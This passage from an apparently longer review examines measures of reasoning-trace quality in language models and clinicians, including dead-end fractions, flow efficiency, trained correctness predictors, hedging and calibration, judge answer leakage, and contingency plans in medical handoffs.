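The fraction also doesn't measure correctness. If the writer had stopped at step 7 and given the wrong answer, 30, the trace would have 8 nodes, 2 of them abandoned, and would still score 0.25. Step 7 would no longer count as failed, because the writer wouldn't have abandoned it. If both traces left out the attempt at a list, the wrong one would score 0 and the right one 0.10, although a lower score is supposed to be better. A writer can lower the score without reasoning any better by leaving dead ends out of the trace or by splitting the other steps. Splitting each of the nine surviving steps in two lowers the fraction to 3 in 21, or 0.14.

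### Dead ends in right and wrong traces

Despite these weaknesses, traces with fewer dead ends tend to be correct more often. Feng and colleagues tested ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and several smaller open models, on 300 questions from American mathematics competitions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They measured each trace's failed-step fraction, its length and its review ratio, the share of its characters in chunks labeled as review. For every correlation, they compared traces only with others for the same question, which holds difficulty constant.

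For most models, traces that were shorter or had less review were more often correct. A lower failed-step fraction was correlated with higher accuracy in all ten models and both subjects. The correlations were clearest on the harder mathematics questions. On easier questions, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces and more review.

It helps to measure review and abandonment separately because they can relate to correctness in opposite ways. On mathematics, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were more often right when they had more review or fewer abandoned steps.

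Feng and colleagues computed 14 other features of each graph, such as its total number of steps and the average number of arrows leaving a node. These had weaker correlations with accuracy, which were significant mainly in mathematics. How early the first dead end came made almost no difference. The strongest correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, even though testing 15 features makes a chance finding more likely, because it recurs in ten models and two subjects.

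A much cruder measure gives similar results. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) had four models answer each question 20 times and counted each use of ten words and phrases, including "but", "wait" and "hmm", as a backtrack. On three mathematics contests, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's traces averaged 95 backtracks when it was right and 352 when it was wrong.

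Hassid and colleagues then sorted the traces into bins by length. Among that model's traces of 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, the correct ones averaged 171 backtracks and the incorrect ones 279. For three of the four models, correct traces had fewer backtracks in nearly all the mathematics bins. For the fourth, the full-size DeepSeek R1, correct traces had more backtracks in six of the seven bins.

Comparing traces of different lengths for the same question gives firmer evidence than sorting by length across questions, because it holds difficulty constant. Hassid and colleagues made this comparison in the same study. A Llama-based model with 49 billion parameters was right 63.4% of the time when they took its shortest trace for each contest question, and 28.9% when they took its longest. Traces were still longer on average for harder questions, so this result is no reason to expect short answers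 to hard questions.

Comparisons between models can show the opposite pattern. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) tested models of several sizes with several styles of prompt, and links higher accuracy to more branching and more convergence (separate lines of reasoning joining). Larger models such as Qwen3-32B had both the highest accuracy and the most complex graphs. These results are compatible with the ones above, because a strong model may explore more than a weak one on every question and still be most likely to succeed in its attempts with the fewest dead ends.

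Feng and colleagues averaged the failed-step fraction over all of each model's traces. Models with lower averages tended to do better on the science questions, but no pattern held across all models.

### Ranking traces and deleting dead ends

A correlation within questions still doesn't show that dead ends cause wrong answers, because misunderstanding a question may lead a model to both. Feng and colleagues present two experiments as causal tests, but only one of them changes any reasoning.

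In the ranking experiment, each model wrote 64 traces for each question in the science set and each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest. Choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on the contest by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. It helped every model on both sets, and it generally helped more than choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew the graphs without access to the answers and was the weakest of the tested models on the contest, so the gain is unlikely to come from Claude solving the problems itself.

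Picking answers with the rule raises accuracy, but the experiment did not change any of the traces. The ranking result is therefore evidence that dead ends help predict wrong answers, and it doesn't show that removing them would correct those answers. Similarly, a doctor who picks the patient with the lowest temperature on each ward will tend to pick a healthy one, but that doesn't mean that cooling the others would cure them.

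When Feng and colleagues repeated the ranking on 180 other competition questions, Qwen's accuracy fell to zero if they chose its shortest trace or the one with the least review. They suspect that Qwen was trained on these questions. That may be true, but it isn't obvious why a model that had memorized the problems would get its shortest traces wrong.

For the editing experiment, they took 80 wrong traces by DeepSeek R1 and 160 by GPT oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and cut each off just after an abandoned branch. The model then continued from three versions of what remained: one with the branch, one without it, and one with a short summary in its place. Eight continuations of each version gave these shares of right answers:

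| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT oss 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT oss 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised the chance of success by 8 to 14 percentage points. This effect is causal because the starting points differ only in the edit. It suggests that a rejected line of reasoning keeps influencing what a model writes next. A summary helped almost as much as removal in three of the four rows, but hardly helped GPT oss 120B after its first failed branch.

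It is less clear that the harm comes from the branch being a dead end. Every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, so any stretch of one is more likely than usual to contain the cause of the error. Removing an equally long stretch that the model had not abandoned might also have helped, and that control would show how much of the gain is specific to dead ends. The experiment also didn't test removing branches from traces that ended in a right answer, where some failed attempts may be useful. In the invented trace, the mistake at step 7 leads the writer to notice the double counting.

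### Flow efficiency

The failed-step fraction gives every surviving step the same weight, however much of the later reasoning passes through it. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of how concentrated the reasoning is. They developed it on grid puzzles such as Sudoku and Tents (in which the solver places tents beside trees). Each node of their graph is a single claim, such as "row 3, column 4 is 9".

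The calculation works like water running through pipes. One liter starts out divided equally among the claims that rely on no earlier claim. At each claim, the water divides equally among the outgoing arrows, and it drains away where there are none. Adding up the water that passes through each claim and dividing by the total gives each claim a share p. The spread of these shares is their entropy,

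H = −Σ p log p,

which is low when a few claims carry most of the flow. The efficiency is then

η = (log n − H) ÷ (log n − log s),

where n is the number of claims in the trace and s is the smallest number of claims that states the solution. Suppose that a trace makes 64 claims and the solution takes 4. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 6 and log s is 2. If the water spreads evenly over all 64 claims, H is 6 and the efficiency is 0. If it is as concentrated as an even spread over 16 claims, H is 4 and the efficiency is 0.5. An even spread over 4 claims gives 1.

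Berdoz and colleagues define the measure for solved puzzles, but the only thing the formula uses from the solution is its size, which is 81 claims for any nine-by-nine Sudoku. The formula does not check whether the flow concentrates on claims that belong to the solution, so a trace that sends all its flow through a few false claims could also score well.

In 85 solved Tents puzzles, efficiency was uncorrelated with trace length (r = −0.05) and moderately correlated with the share of claims that were true (r = 0.33). At matched puzzle sizes, ten failed traces had an average efficiency of 0.055, compared with 0.127 for 35 correct ones. But the number of claims in a trace predicted the share that were true better than efficiency did (r = −0.67). Berdoz and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since harder puzzles produce larger graphs and more mistakes. This is plausible, but longer traces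 had a smaller share of true claims even among puzzles of the same size.

The graphs also contain errors and vary with the model that extracts them. When Berdoz and colleagues checked 200 inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise. They report that efficiency varied by only 1.9% across six language models that extracted the claims, but average efficiency for the same Qwen3 traces ranged from 0.15 to 0.29 depending on the extractor. A comparison of two sets of traces on this measure should therefore use the same extractor for both.

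### Predictors trained on right and wrong answers

The failed-step fraction and flow efficiency are metrics with fixed formulas, which researchers can then test for correlation with right answers. Other researchers start with many graphs, labeled by whether they led to right answers, and have a program look for what distinguishes the two groups.

A trained predictor of this kind can score a new trace without an answer key, but it needs a key for the traces it learns from, so nobody can train one on a task that has no key. It can also use anything that correlates with correctness, including the length of the trace and the difficulty of the question. Its accuracy measures how much information the graphs contain about correctness, but doesn't show that any particular structure is good.

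Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, built LCoT2Tree, which turns a reasoning trace into a tree and uses the tree to predict whether the answer is right. A language model first condenses the trace into a sketch of its main steps. A program splits the full trace into "thoughts" at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". The language model then matches each thought to steps in the sketch and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. A thought that does not advance beyond the current step of the sketch starts a new branch of the tree. A graph neural network, which learns from nodes and the links between them, makes the prediction.

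Half the responses were right and half were wrong, so guessing would be correct half the time. Averaged over the datasets, predictions from length alone were 67–72% accurate for the five models tested, and predictions from the trees were 71–77% accurate. The trees improved on length alone by 7 to 15 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, but by less than 2 on a programming test. The tree features include a running count of tokens, so the network could use length as well as shape.

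The trees also contain a lot of information about the question. A network could tell mathematics questions from science questions 84% of the time using trees from one model's traces, while predictions based on length were no better than chance. Some of the accuracy at predicting right answers may therefore come from recognizing kinds of question that the model tends to get wrong.

Jiang and colleagues used a program that highlights the links the network relied on most. They found four patterns in wrong responses. Some traces had many explorations or checks branching from one point, and some repeated thoughts within a single step. Others went from an early step to a much deeper one with hardly a branch, or skipped several steps. If too much and too little branching are both associated with failure, no score that simply rises with branching will suit every trace. The team counted these patterns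 in 100 wrong responses, but showing how strongly each pattern signals failure would require counting them in correct responses too.

The predictor helped somewhat in choosing among ten responses by the same model. On hard programming problems, the response with the highest-scoring tree was right 61.5% of the time for a DeepSeek model, compared with 56.9% for the shortest response. On hard mathematics problems, choosing by tree score was right 66.0% of the time, well below the 80.4% for a majority vote among the ten answers. Weighting the votes by tree score raised the majority vote's accuracy to 82.5%, but didn't improve it for a second model.

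High accuracy also means little when one outcome is much more common than the other. In *Playing Psychic*, Fang, He and colleagues (2026) trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B had solved programming tasks. The features described the shape of a "thought tree", the length and wording of the trace, and the kinds of step in it. The researchers trained the forests on tasks with a single program (level 1) and tested them on chains of two and three programs as well.

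They report accuracies of up to 89%. The table compares their figures with a constant guess, which always predicts the more common outcome. The guess's accuracy follows from how often each model solved the tasks, assuming the test traces have about the same proportion of right answers.

| Task and level | R1: forest | R1: constant guess | QwQ: forest | QwQ: constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a program's output, 1 | 88% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
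| Predict a program's output, 2 | 75% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| Predict a program's output, 3 | 73% | 79% | 74% | 72% |
| Fill in missing code, 1 | 79% | 69% | 79% | 51% |
| Fill in missing code, 2 | 83% | 83% | 74% | 87% |
| Fill in missing code, 3 | 81% | 84% | 71% | 91% |

The forests did clearly better on missing code at level 1, where right and wrong answers were more evenly balanced. In half of the twelve comparisons, they did worse than the constant guess. A constant guess can't separate good traces from bad ones, so a forest could still be useful even where it did worse. But the figures support the claim that structure strongly predicts correctness only inconsistently.

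On a third task, translating code between languages, one of the three most important features for DeepSeek R1 was whether the target language was Fortran. R1 translated Java into C correctly 94% of the time and into Fortran 58% of the time, so this feature reflects how hard the task is and carries no information about the reasoning. The tree does seem to add information that the other features lack, because removing its features lowered the forest's accuracy on missing code for R1.

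Fang and colleagues also had the models retry traces with unusual features, and report success rates as high as 80%. For that figure, R1 retried 20 single-program traces that the team already knew were wrong, and succeeded on 16. On chains of three programs, the success rate was 10 out of 66. Plain second attempts would have been a useful comparison, since R1 solved 94% of the single-program tasks on its first try.

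A tree cannot show two lines of reasoning that merge. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, used graphs that can, and did not give their predictor the text of the steps. On graduate-level science questions, the predictor was right about 65–71% of the time for three models, compared with 63–68% for LCoT2Tree and 58–66% for length alone. A simple regression on counts, such as the numbers of nodes and links, did worse than length. The extra information therefore seems to lie in something less obvious than the graph's size or density.

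When the predictor correctly identified a right answer, it relied most on the first 20–25% of the steps in the graph, where the models mainly set out the problem and divided it into parts. It relied more on steps around the middle when it correctly predicted a wrong answer, especially on synthesis nodes, which combine many earlier lines of reasoning. Banfi and colleagues caution that this does not establish that those nodes cause the error. The method explains the predictor, and a step can be informative without having had much influence on the answer. For instance, a hard problem may simply have more results to combine.

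The same graphs barely helped identify false steps. A second predictor recognized 66.5% of the steps that a model judge had labeled redundant, but only 7.9% of those the judge had labeled hallucinated, meaning they contained an error such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. A graph shows how a step relates to its neighbors, which determines whether the step is redundant, but an arithmetic error usually doesn't change those connections.

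### Comparing the graphs of clinical cases

Medicine appears to be a counterexample to the link between structure and accuracy. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) asked whether language models reason about similar patients in similar ways. Researchers who study diagnosis believe that experts organize their knowledge into schemas, reusable patterns for problems such as chest pain. If models had anything like schemas, their graphs for two patients with related diseases should look alike.

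Five models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, diagnosed 50 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* under three prompts, producing 750 traces. GPT-5.4 then converted each trace into a graph. Its nodes include the patient's findings and the candidate diagnoses, and its links show, for example, that a finding supports or counts against a diagnosis. Patel compared pairs of graphs with a composite score from 0 to 1. Three of its components measure overlap in content (findings, diagnoses and descriptive terms such as "acute-onset"), and the other two compare form (the mix of link patterns and the share of links that discriminate between diagnoses).

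Related cases had an average similarity of 0.475 and unrelated ones 0.472. When two models worked on the same case, their graphs had a similarity of 0.488 if both were right and 0.484 if both were wrong, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patel takes this as evidence that accuracy and graph structure measure different aspects of a model's behavior.

The composite could hardly have shown anything else, because its two structural components supply about 89% of the total and were close to their maximum for almost any pair of graphs. About 11% comes from a rule that treats two graphs with no descriptive terms as identical in that respect. Overlap in findings and diagnoses contributes about 0.3%. Even after Patel shuffled the labels on the nodes, the average similarity was 0.466. The paper reports all of this and describes the composite as insensitive to content by construction.

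The quality of the graphs is also uncertain. Patel, a physician and the study's sole author, compared 30 graphs with their traces and judged 98.4% of the links correct. No other clinician reviewed them, so the study can't report agreement between clinicians. Claude Opus 4.7 also extracted graphs from 20 of the traces, and their similarity to GPT-5.4's graphs was 0.593. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own extractions, the similarity was 0.825. Shuffled labels gave 0.466, so the agreement between the two models was only about a third of the way from that baseline to GPT-5.4's agreement with itself. GPT-5.4 had the correct diagnosis when it drew the graphs, so the answer could have influenced them, but graphs drawn without it for 20 traces were very similar to the originals (0.862).

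Even a better similarity score could miss differences between right and wrong traces that are clear from the failed-step fraction. Suppose two right traces for a case have fractions of 0.10 and 0.12, and two wrong ones have 0.30 and 0.32. The fraction separates right from wrong perfectly, but if similarity is 1 minus the difference, as in one of the study's components, both pairs score 0.98. Comparing a right trace with a wrong one would reveal the gap, because their similarity would be only about 0.80, but Patel's analysis of accuracy includes only pairs with the same outcome.

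Similarity measures how close two graphs are, while the failed-step fraction scores each graph on a scale from worse to better. The figures of 0.488 and 0.484 could therefore occur whether structure and accuracy are strongly related or unrelated. The clinical graphs record when a model promotes or demotes a diagnosis, but they don't mark abandoned steps, so whether the failed-step fraction predicts accuracy in diagnosis remains untested.

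## Expressed uncertainty and if-then plans

In a graph of reasoning steps, "this is a pulmonary embolism" and "this might be a pulmonary embolism" can look the same. A careful writer uses "might" where the evidence is weak, so that readers know how far to trust the claim. A scorer who wants to credit this has to decide whether to reward any expressed doubt or only doubt that the evidence warrants.

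### Three measures of doubt

The simplest measure is how often expressions of doubt appear in a trace. A program can count phrases such as "possibly" and "I am not sure" without any knowledge of the subject.

Another measure is whether the expressed doubt matches the strength of the argument. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from one vague symptom should sound unsure, but not if an ECG and a raised troponin also clearly point to one. A grader can score this without knowing the correct diagnosis but must judge how well the evidence supports the claim, so the measure is only partly structural.

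Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right, can't be scored without the answers. Suppose that a student answers ten quiz questions. She writes "80% sure" beside five of her answers and "maybe, 40% sure" beside the other five. This is how she would do under three possible answer keys:

| Answer key | Right when "80% sure" | Right when "40% sure" | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Answers with "maybe" |
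|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 points | 5 |
| B | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20 points | 5 |
| C | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 40 points | 5 |

Her text is identical in all three rows, so anything a program calculates from the text alone is identical too. The count of "maybe" is 5 whether her calibration is perfect or terrible. Ten answers are also too few to measure calibration well, since a student whose confidence was exactly right in the long run would produce the pattern in row A only about 14% of the time.

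Even perfect calibration can be uninformative. A student who writes "60% sure" beside all ten answers and gets six right has no gap between confidence and accuracy, but her confidence doesn't help anyone find the four mistakes. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* distinguishes a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence from their ability to tell which of their own decisions are right. That ability is more relevant to hedges, because "possibly" has no percentage attached. Researchers often measure it with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer sounds less certain than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

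### Hedges in models' answers

Language models hedge more when they are wrong, but the difference is too small to be very useful. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models 142 factual questions and recorded whether the answers contained hedges such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

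The models were also given a version of each question without a detail needed to answer it. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?", which nobody can answer without guessing who the chief is. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They hedged 27.3% of these errors, compared with 22.3% of their errors on the complete questions, a difference that chance could explain. Only 5.7% of the attempted answers stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing.

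These figures may understate how much models hedge in longer traces, because the prompt asked for concise answers and Sadi and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on which answers were hedged (kappa 0.50), but agreed on every one after rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again. They also marked answers right or wrong, which could have influenced their judgments of hedging.

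*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) likewise found words such as "might" and "could" more often in incorrect reasoning. The paper describes this both as filler that covers for weak reasoning and as partly successful calibration. The finding is compatible with either explanation.

Counting hedges also assumes that a hedge expresses about the same amount of doubt wherever it appears. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the question several more times and measured how often the new answers did not contradict that sentence. For each phrase, they then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing it in a dataset.

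The average confidence associated with a hedge such as "I think" predicted confidence in new sentences less accurately across datasets than within one. The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and 0.12 to 0.29 across datasets. The same hedge may therefore express different amounts of doubt in different subjects, which would make hedge counts hard to compare between them.

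Most models ranked the phrases in a fairly stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from counting the absence of a hedge as a phrase. Without it, the average rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge seems to be more informative than which hedge they choose, so giving "possibly" more weight than "probably" is unlikely to improve a count much. But Liu and Cohan measured the models' self-consistency, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

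### Behavioral Lift

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* compares doubt with other behaviors in a much larger set of traces. The paper covers 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, of which eight work with text only and seven also take images. They produced 15,282 traces on six benchmarks of logic, mathematics, general knowledge and visual puzzles. GPT-4o then labeled each trace for nine behaviors. The association of a behavior b with correctness is its Behavioral Lift:

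Lift(b) = P(correct | b present) − P(correct | b absent).

One of the labels is for confidence that matches the strength of the reasoning. The paper calls this "confidence calibration", but it is the second of the three measures above, so "matched confidence" is a clearer name. These are the results for four behaviors in the text-only models:

| Behavior | Right when present | Right when absent | Lift (points) |
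|---|---|---|---|
| Matched confidence | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 |
| Self-correction | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 |
| Hypothesis testing | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 |

The behaviors ranked in the same order in the models that take images, from +72.2 for matched confidence to −16.1 for acknowledging uncertainty. Applying appropriate knowledge, a behavior that depends heavily on content, had a lift of +80.3 in the text-only models.

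Lift pools easy and hard questions, so difficulty could produce the negative figure for doubt. To check this, the researchers collected eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. The "thinking" version has training in long reasoning before it answers, and the "instruct" version has training in following instructions. For each problem, they subtracted the accuracy of traces without a behavior from the accuracy of traces with it:

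| Behavior | Thinking version (points) | Instruct version (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched confidence | +30.5 | +51.8 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Acknowledging uncertainty | +0.6 | −9.4 |

The figures of +0.6 and +2.8 are compatible with no association, so the thinking version's doubt did not help identify which of its attempts at a problem were right. This suggests that problem difficulty accounts for much of the negative lift, at least in thinking models, although the check covers only one small model family and one subject.

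Among traces in which the judge detected a failure, those with a self-correction were right 39 percentage points more often than those without. Feng and Hassid found that right traces usually had fewer dead ends and reversals. The results don't conflict, because the self-correction label records only whether a trace corrects itself, not how often. One useful correction can fix an answer even if 300 uses of "wait" suggest that the model is stuck.

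On the text benchmarks, the thinking models expressed doubt in 25–53% of traces, compared with 4–10% for the instruct models. Matched confidence was about equally common in both. A score that rewarded hedging would therefore favor thinking models, even though hedging is a weak sign of whether they are right.

A prompt can also make a model express more doubt. When the thinking version of Qwen3-4B was told to express doubt at every step, the share of traces with doubt on a mathematics benchmark rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On a second set of mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. Counting uncertainty markers would therefore give the model a higher score even though it got more answers wrong.

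To check the labels, the researchers compared GPT-4o with three other model judges on 600 mathematics traces. Kappa was 0.71–0.79 for acknowledging uncertainty, 0.56–0.81 for matched confidence, 0.53–0.82 for self-correction and 0.51–0.59 for hypothesis testing. They also checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with 95.1% of GPT-4o's decisions on six behaviors, a kappa of 0.90. The labels are consistent enough to compare averages, but the judges could still share an error.

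### A judge that knew the answer

GPT-4o had access to the correct answer when it labeled each trace. This matters most for matched confidence, because GPT-4o had to judge whether a trace's confidence suited its reasoning, whereas phrases like "I'm not sure" can be identified directly from the text. If a trace's answer was wrong, GPT-4o may have been more likely to judge its reasoning weak and its confidence misplaced. Some of the lift of +79.6 could therefore come from answer leakage.

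The labels of wrong traces give good reason to suspect this. The paper counts a trace as having matched confidence if it is unsure when its reasoning is weak, so a trace with a wrong answer can qualify. About 970 of the roughly 3,150 wrong traces from the text-only models expressed doubt, but fewer than 20 wrong traces received the label. The researchers also tested seven of the strongest commercial and open models on graduate-level science questions. More than 230 wrong responses expressed doubt, but only one wrong response was labeled as having matched confidence.

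The problem appears in one of the paper's examples, where a model has to work out which way a skater ends up facing after she starts facing north and spins 2,250 degrees to her right. The correct answer is east. The model wavers between east and west, writes that it is confused, and gets the answer wrong. Its doubt seems to fit its reasoning very well, but the paper presents this trace only as an example of acknowledging uncertainty. It presents two other confused traces, which ended in right answers, as examples of both acknowledging uncertainty and matched confidence.

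If the judge had credited every wrong trace that expressed doubt, the lift would have fallen, by a rough calculation, from +79.6 to about +55. That is still far above the lift for any of the other three behaviors in the table, because most wrong traces expressed no doubt and the judge was right to fail them. But some traces may have expressed doubt about the wrong step, which would make +55 too low. It could also be too high, since seeing that an answer is right may lead a judge to overrate the reasoning behind it.

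The researchers ran several controls, none of which had a judge label the traces without the answer:

- **Lucky guesses.** Only 3.4% of right answers with faulty reasoning received the label, compared with 95.9% of those with sound reasoning. The judge therefore didn't simply copy whether the answer was right. But it decided which answers were lucky in the same pass, with the answer in view, and this control says nothing about wrong traces.
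- **Random errors.** After the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random, matched confidence still had a lift of +47.7. Leakage is a systematic error in favor of right answers, so random flips can't imitate it.
- **Comparisons within a question.** These hold difficulty constant, but the judge still knew which of the eight traces were right.
- **Internal activity.** A simple classifier could partly predict the label from the model's internal activity, even among right answers only. It could not be tested on wrong answers, because too few of them had the label.

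The prompting experiment gives some independent evidence because it measured accuracy with the answer key rather than the judge. A prompt that encouraged matched confidence, appropriate knowledge and attention to missing information raised accuracy on the first mathematics benchmark from 84.8% to 90.6%. But the prompt encouraged all three at once, and the share of traces with matched confidence rose by only 3.4 points, so matched confidence may not explain the gain.

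Matched confidence probably goes with right answers, but its measured lift may partly reflect the judge having seen the answer key. Relabeling the wrong traces with the answer hidden would be an easy check. Giving the judge a false answer for some of the right traces would be a stronger test, because any label that changed would have depended on the key.

### Clinicians' confidence

Doctors' confidence follows their accuracy only loosely. In a 2013 experiment, 118 American internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence only dropped from 7.2 to 6.4. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests, so overconfidence may have kept some of them from finding their mistakes.

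More information can make overconfidence worse. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* describes a classic experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, in which clinicians diagnosed one patient in stages, learning more each time. Their confidence rose substantially, but their accuracy rose only modestly. A case note with many findings may therefore sound more certain than a shorter one without being much more accurate.

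Some other results are slightly more favorable. *Periodontal precision* found a correlation of 0.36 between average confidence and average accuracy among dentists and dental students, so confidence accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy. For the students alone, the correlation was 0.16 and could have been due to chance. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* found that confidence accounted for about 3% of the variation in accuracy among medical residents.

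Those correlations compare people, so they test whether more confident clinicians are better ones, but not whether a clinician is more confident about the cases they get right, which is what a reader of a single case note wants to know. The residents had some sense of which cases these were, since they found the cases they diagnosed correctly less complex and put less effort into them. But they wanted to consult another resource nearly as often in the cases they got right (59%) as in those they got wrong (68%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

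All of these experiments measured confidence by asking participants directly, and none counted hedges in written notes. A doctor can feel unsure and still write a note without hedges, or hedge out of habit or fear of a lawsuit. If felt confidence predicts accuracy poorly, a count of hedges is unlikely to predict it better.

### What an if-then plan adds

A hedge only expresses uncertainty, whereas in an if-then plan the writer states what they will do or conclude under each possible finding. For example, a doctor who writes "this may be pneumonia" has expressed doubt. By adding "if the X-ray is clear, I will stop the antibiotics," the doctor also names the evidence that would resolve the doubt and commits to a response.

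A scorer counts if-then plans by looking for actions or conclusions that depend on something the writer doesn't yet know. Searching for the word "if" works poorly because it picks up phrases like "if I remember correctly" and misses plans like "scan her unless the blood test is negative."

A plain count gives an empty plan the same credit as a useful one. Three invented instructions for a night nurse show the difference:

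| Plan | Names a finding | Gives a threshold | Gives an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If anything changes, we will reconsider." | No | No | No |
| "If her fever comes back, call me." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "If her temperature goes above 38.5 °C, take blood cultures and call me." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each counts as one plan, but only the third specifies exactly when the nurse should act and what to do. A scorer could give one point for each "yes", for scores of 0, 2 and 3. This needs no answer key and is harder to inflate than a hedge count because the writer has to commit to something. The plan "if her temperature goes above 43 °C, take blood cultures and call me" would still get full marks, although almost no patient gets that hot. Checking that a threshold is sensible takes medical knowledge.

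A specific plan can also miss the diagnosis. In the invented chest-pain case, neither result of the first doctor's blood test would have led her to look for the torn aorta.

### Contingency plans in patient handoffs

Hospital doctors have used if-then plans for years when handing patients over to the next doctor at the end of a shift. I-PASS, a widely used method, is named after its five parts: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back. In the contingency plans, the outgoing doctor explains what might go wrong and what to do if it does.

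*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) tested I-PASS in nine pediatric residency programs in the United States and Canada. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that the patients had become easier to treat. Research nurses also checked samples of the handoffs for key elements. All nine written elements and all five spoken ones became more common, and handoffs took no longer than before.

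These results don't isolate the effect of the contingency plan. The program also included the other four parts of I-PASS, a two-hour workshop, role-playing, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign. The study compared periods before and after the program, and the nurses who scored the handoffs knew which period each came from. The fall in errors could have come mainly from better patient summaries or from the repetition at the end of each handoff.

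*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* scored 705 written handoffs for nine elements, including contingency plans. These plans became more common, and the improvement lasted at least 18 months. This shows that training can get doctors to write them. But the score recorded only whether each element was present, so it doesn't show whether a plan was specific or whether anyone acted on it.

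No study appears to have tested contingency plans separately from the rest of a handoff, or shown that doctors who write more of them diagnose more accurately. The reasons for counting them are that a handoff package that includes them has succeeded and that a specific plan is plausibly useful to the reader. A hospital could test their effect by giving some wards a handoff form with a line for contingencies and other wards the same form without it.

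### If-then plans in health advice

Doctors also make if-then plans for patients, for example by telling them which symptoms should bring them back. They call this safety-netting. *Role of communicating diagnostic uncertainty in the safety-netting process* recorded hospital doctors saying what they would tell patients in four written cases where the diagnosis was uncertain. A scorer could use transcripts like these to compare how specific different doctors' plans are.

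Guidelines for language models that give health advice include a similar requirement. *ClinAlign* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that a model can reduce by asking the user for details from uncertainty that only an examination or test can resolve. In serious cases of the second kind, the model should not only state its limits but also avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a safe next step, such as which clinician to see or when to seek urgent care.

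It is less clear whether an if-then plan should earn the same credit as a question. HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released for testing models, includes cases that are emergencies only under certain conditions. For these, a reply passes if it either states the conditions or asks for the missing facts. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) used 453 of the conversations, 180 of them conditional, and at first applied a stricter rule that required the model to seek the missing facts before deciding. "If the pain spreads to your arm, call an ambulance; otherwise see your doctor this week" would fail under that rule, although it would pass under HealthBench's.

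Each definition has merit. A question can lead to advice that fits the person, but it helps only if they reply. An if-then plan works even if they leave the chat, provided they can recognize the symptom it names. Both definitions classify conversations, and the study scored models on whether their classifications matched those of most physicians. It therefore doesn't show which kind of reply leads patients to make better decisions.

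## Composite scores and the model judges behind them

Hedges, dead ends and if-then plans each describe one aspect of a trace, and a trace can do well on one and badly on another. Anyone who wants to compare models or students on reasoning as a whole has to combine the features into one score or report them separately as a profile. A single score requires a weight for each feature. Model judges also rate many of the features, and their errors carry over into the total.

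### What the weights assume

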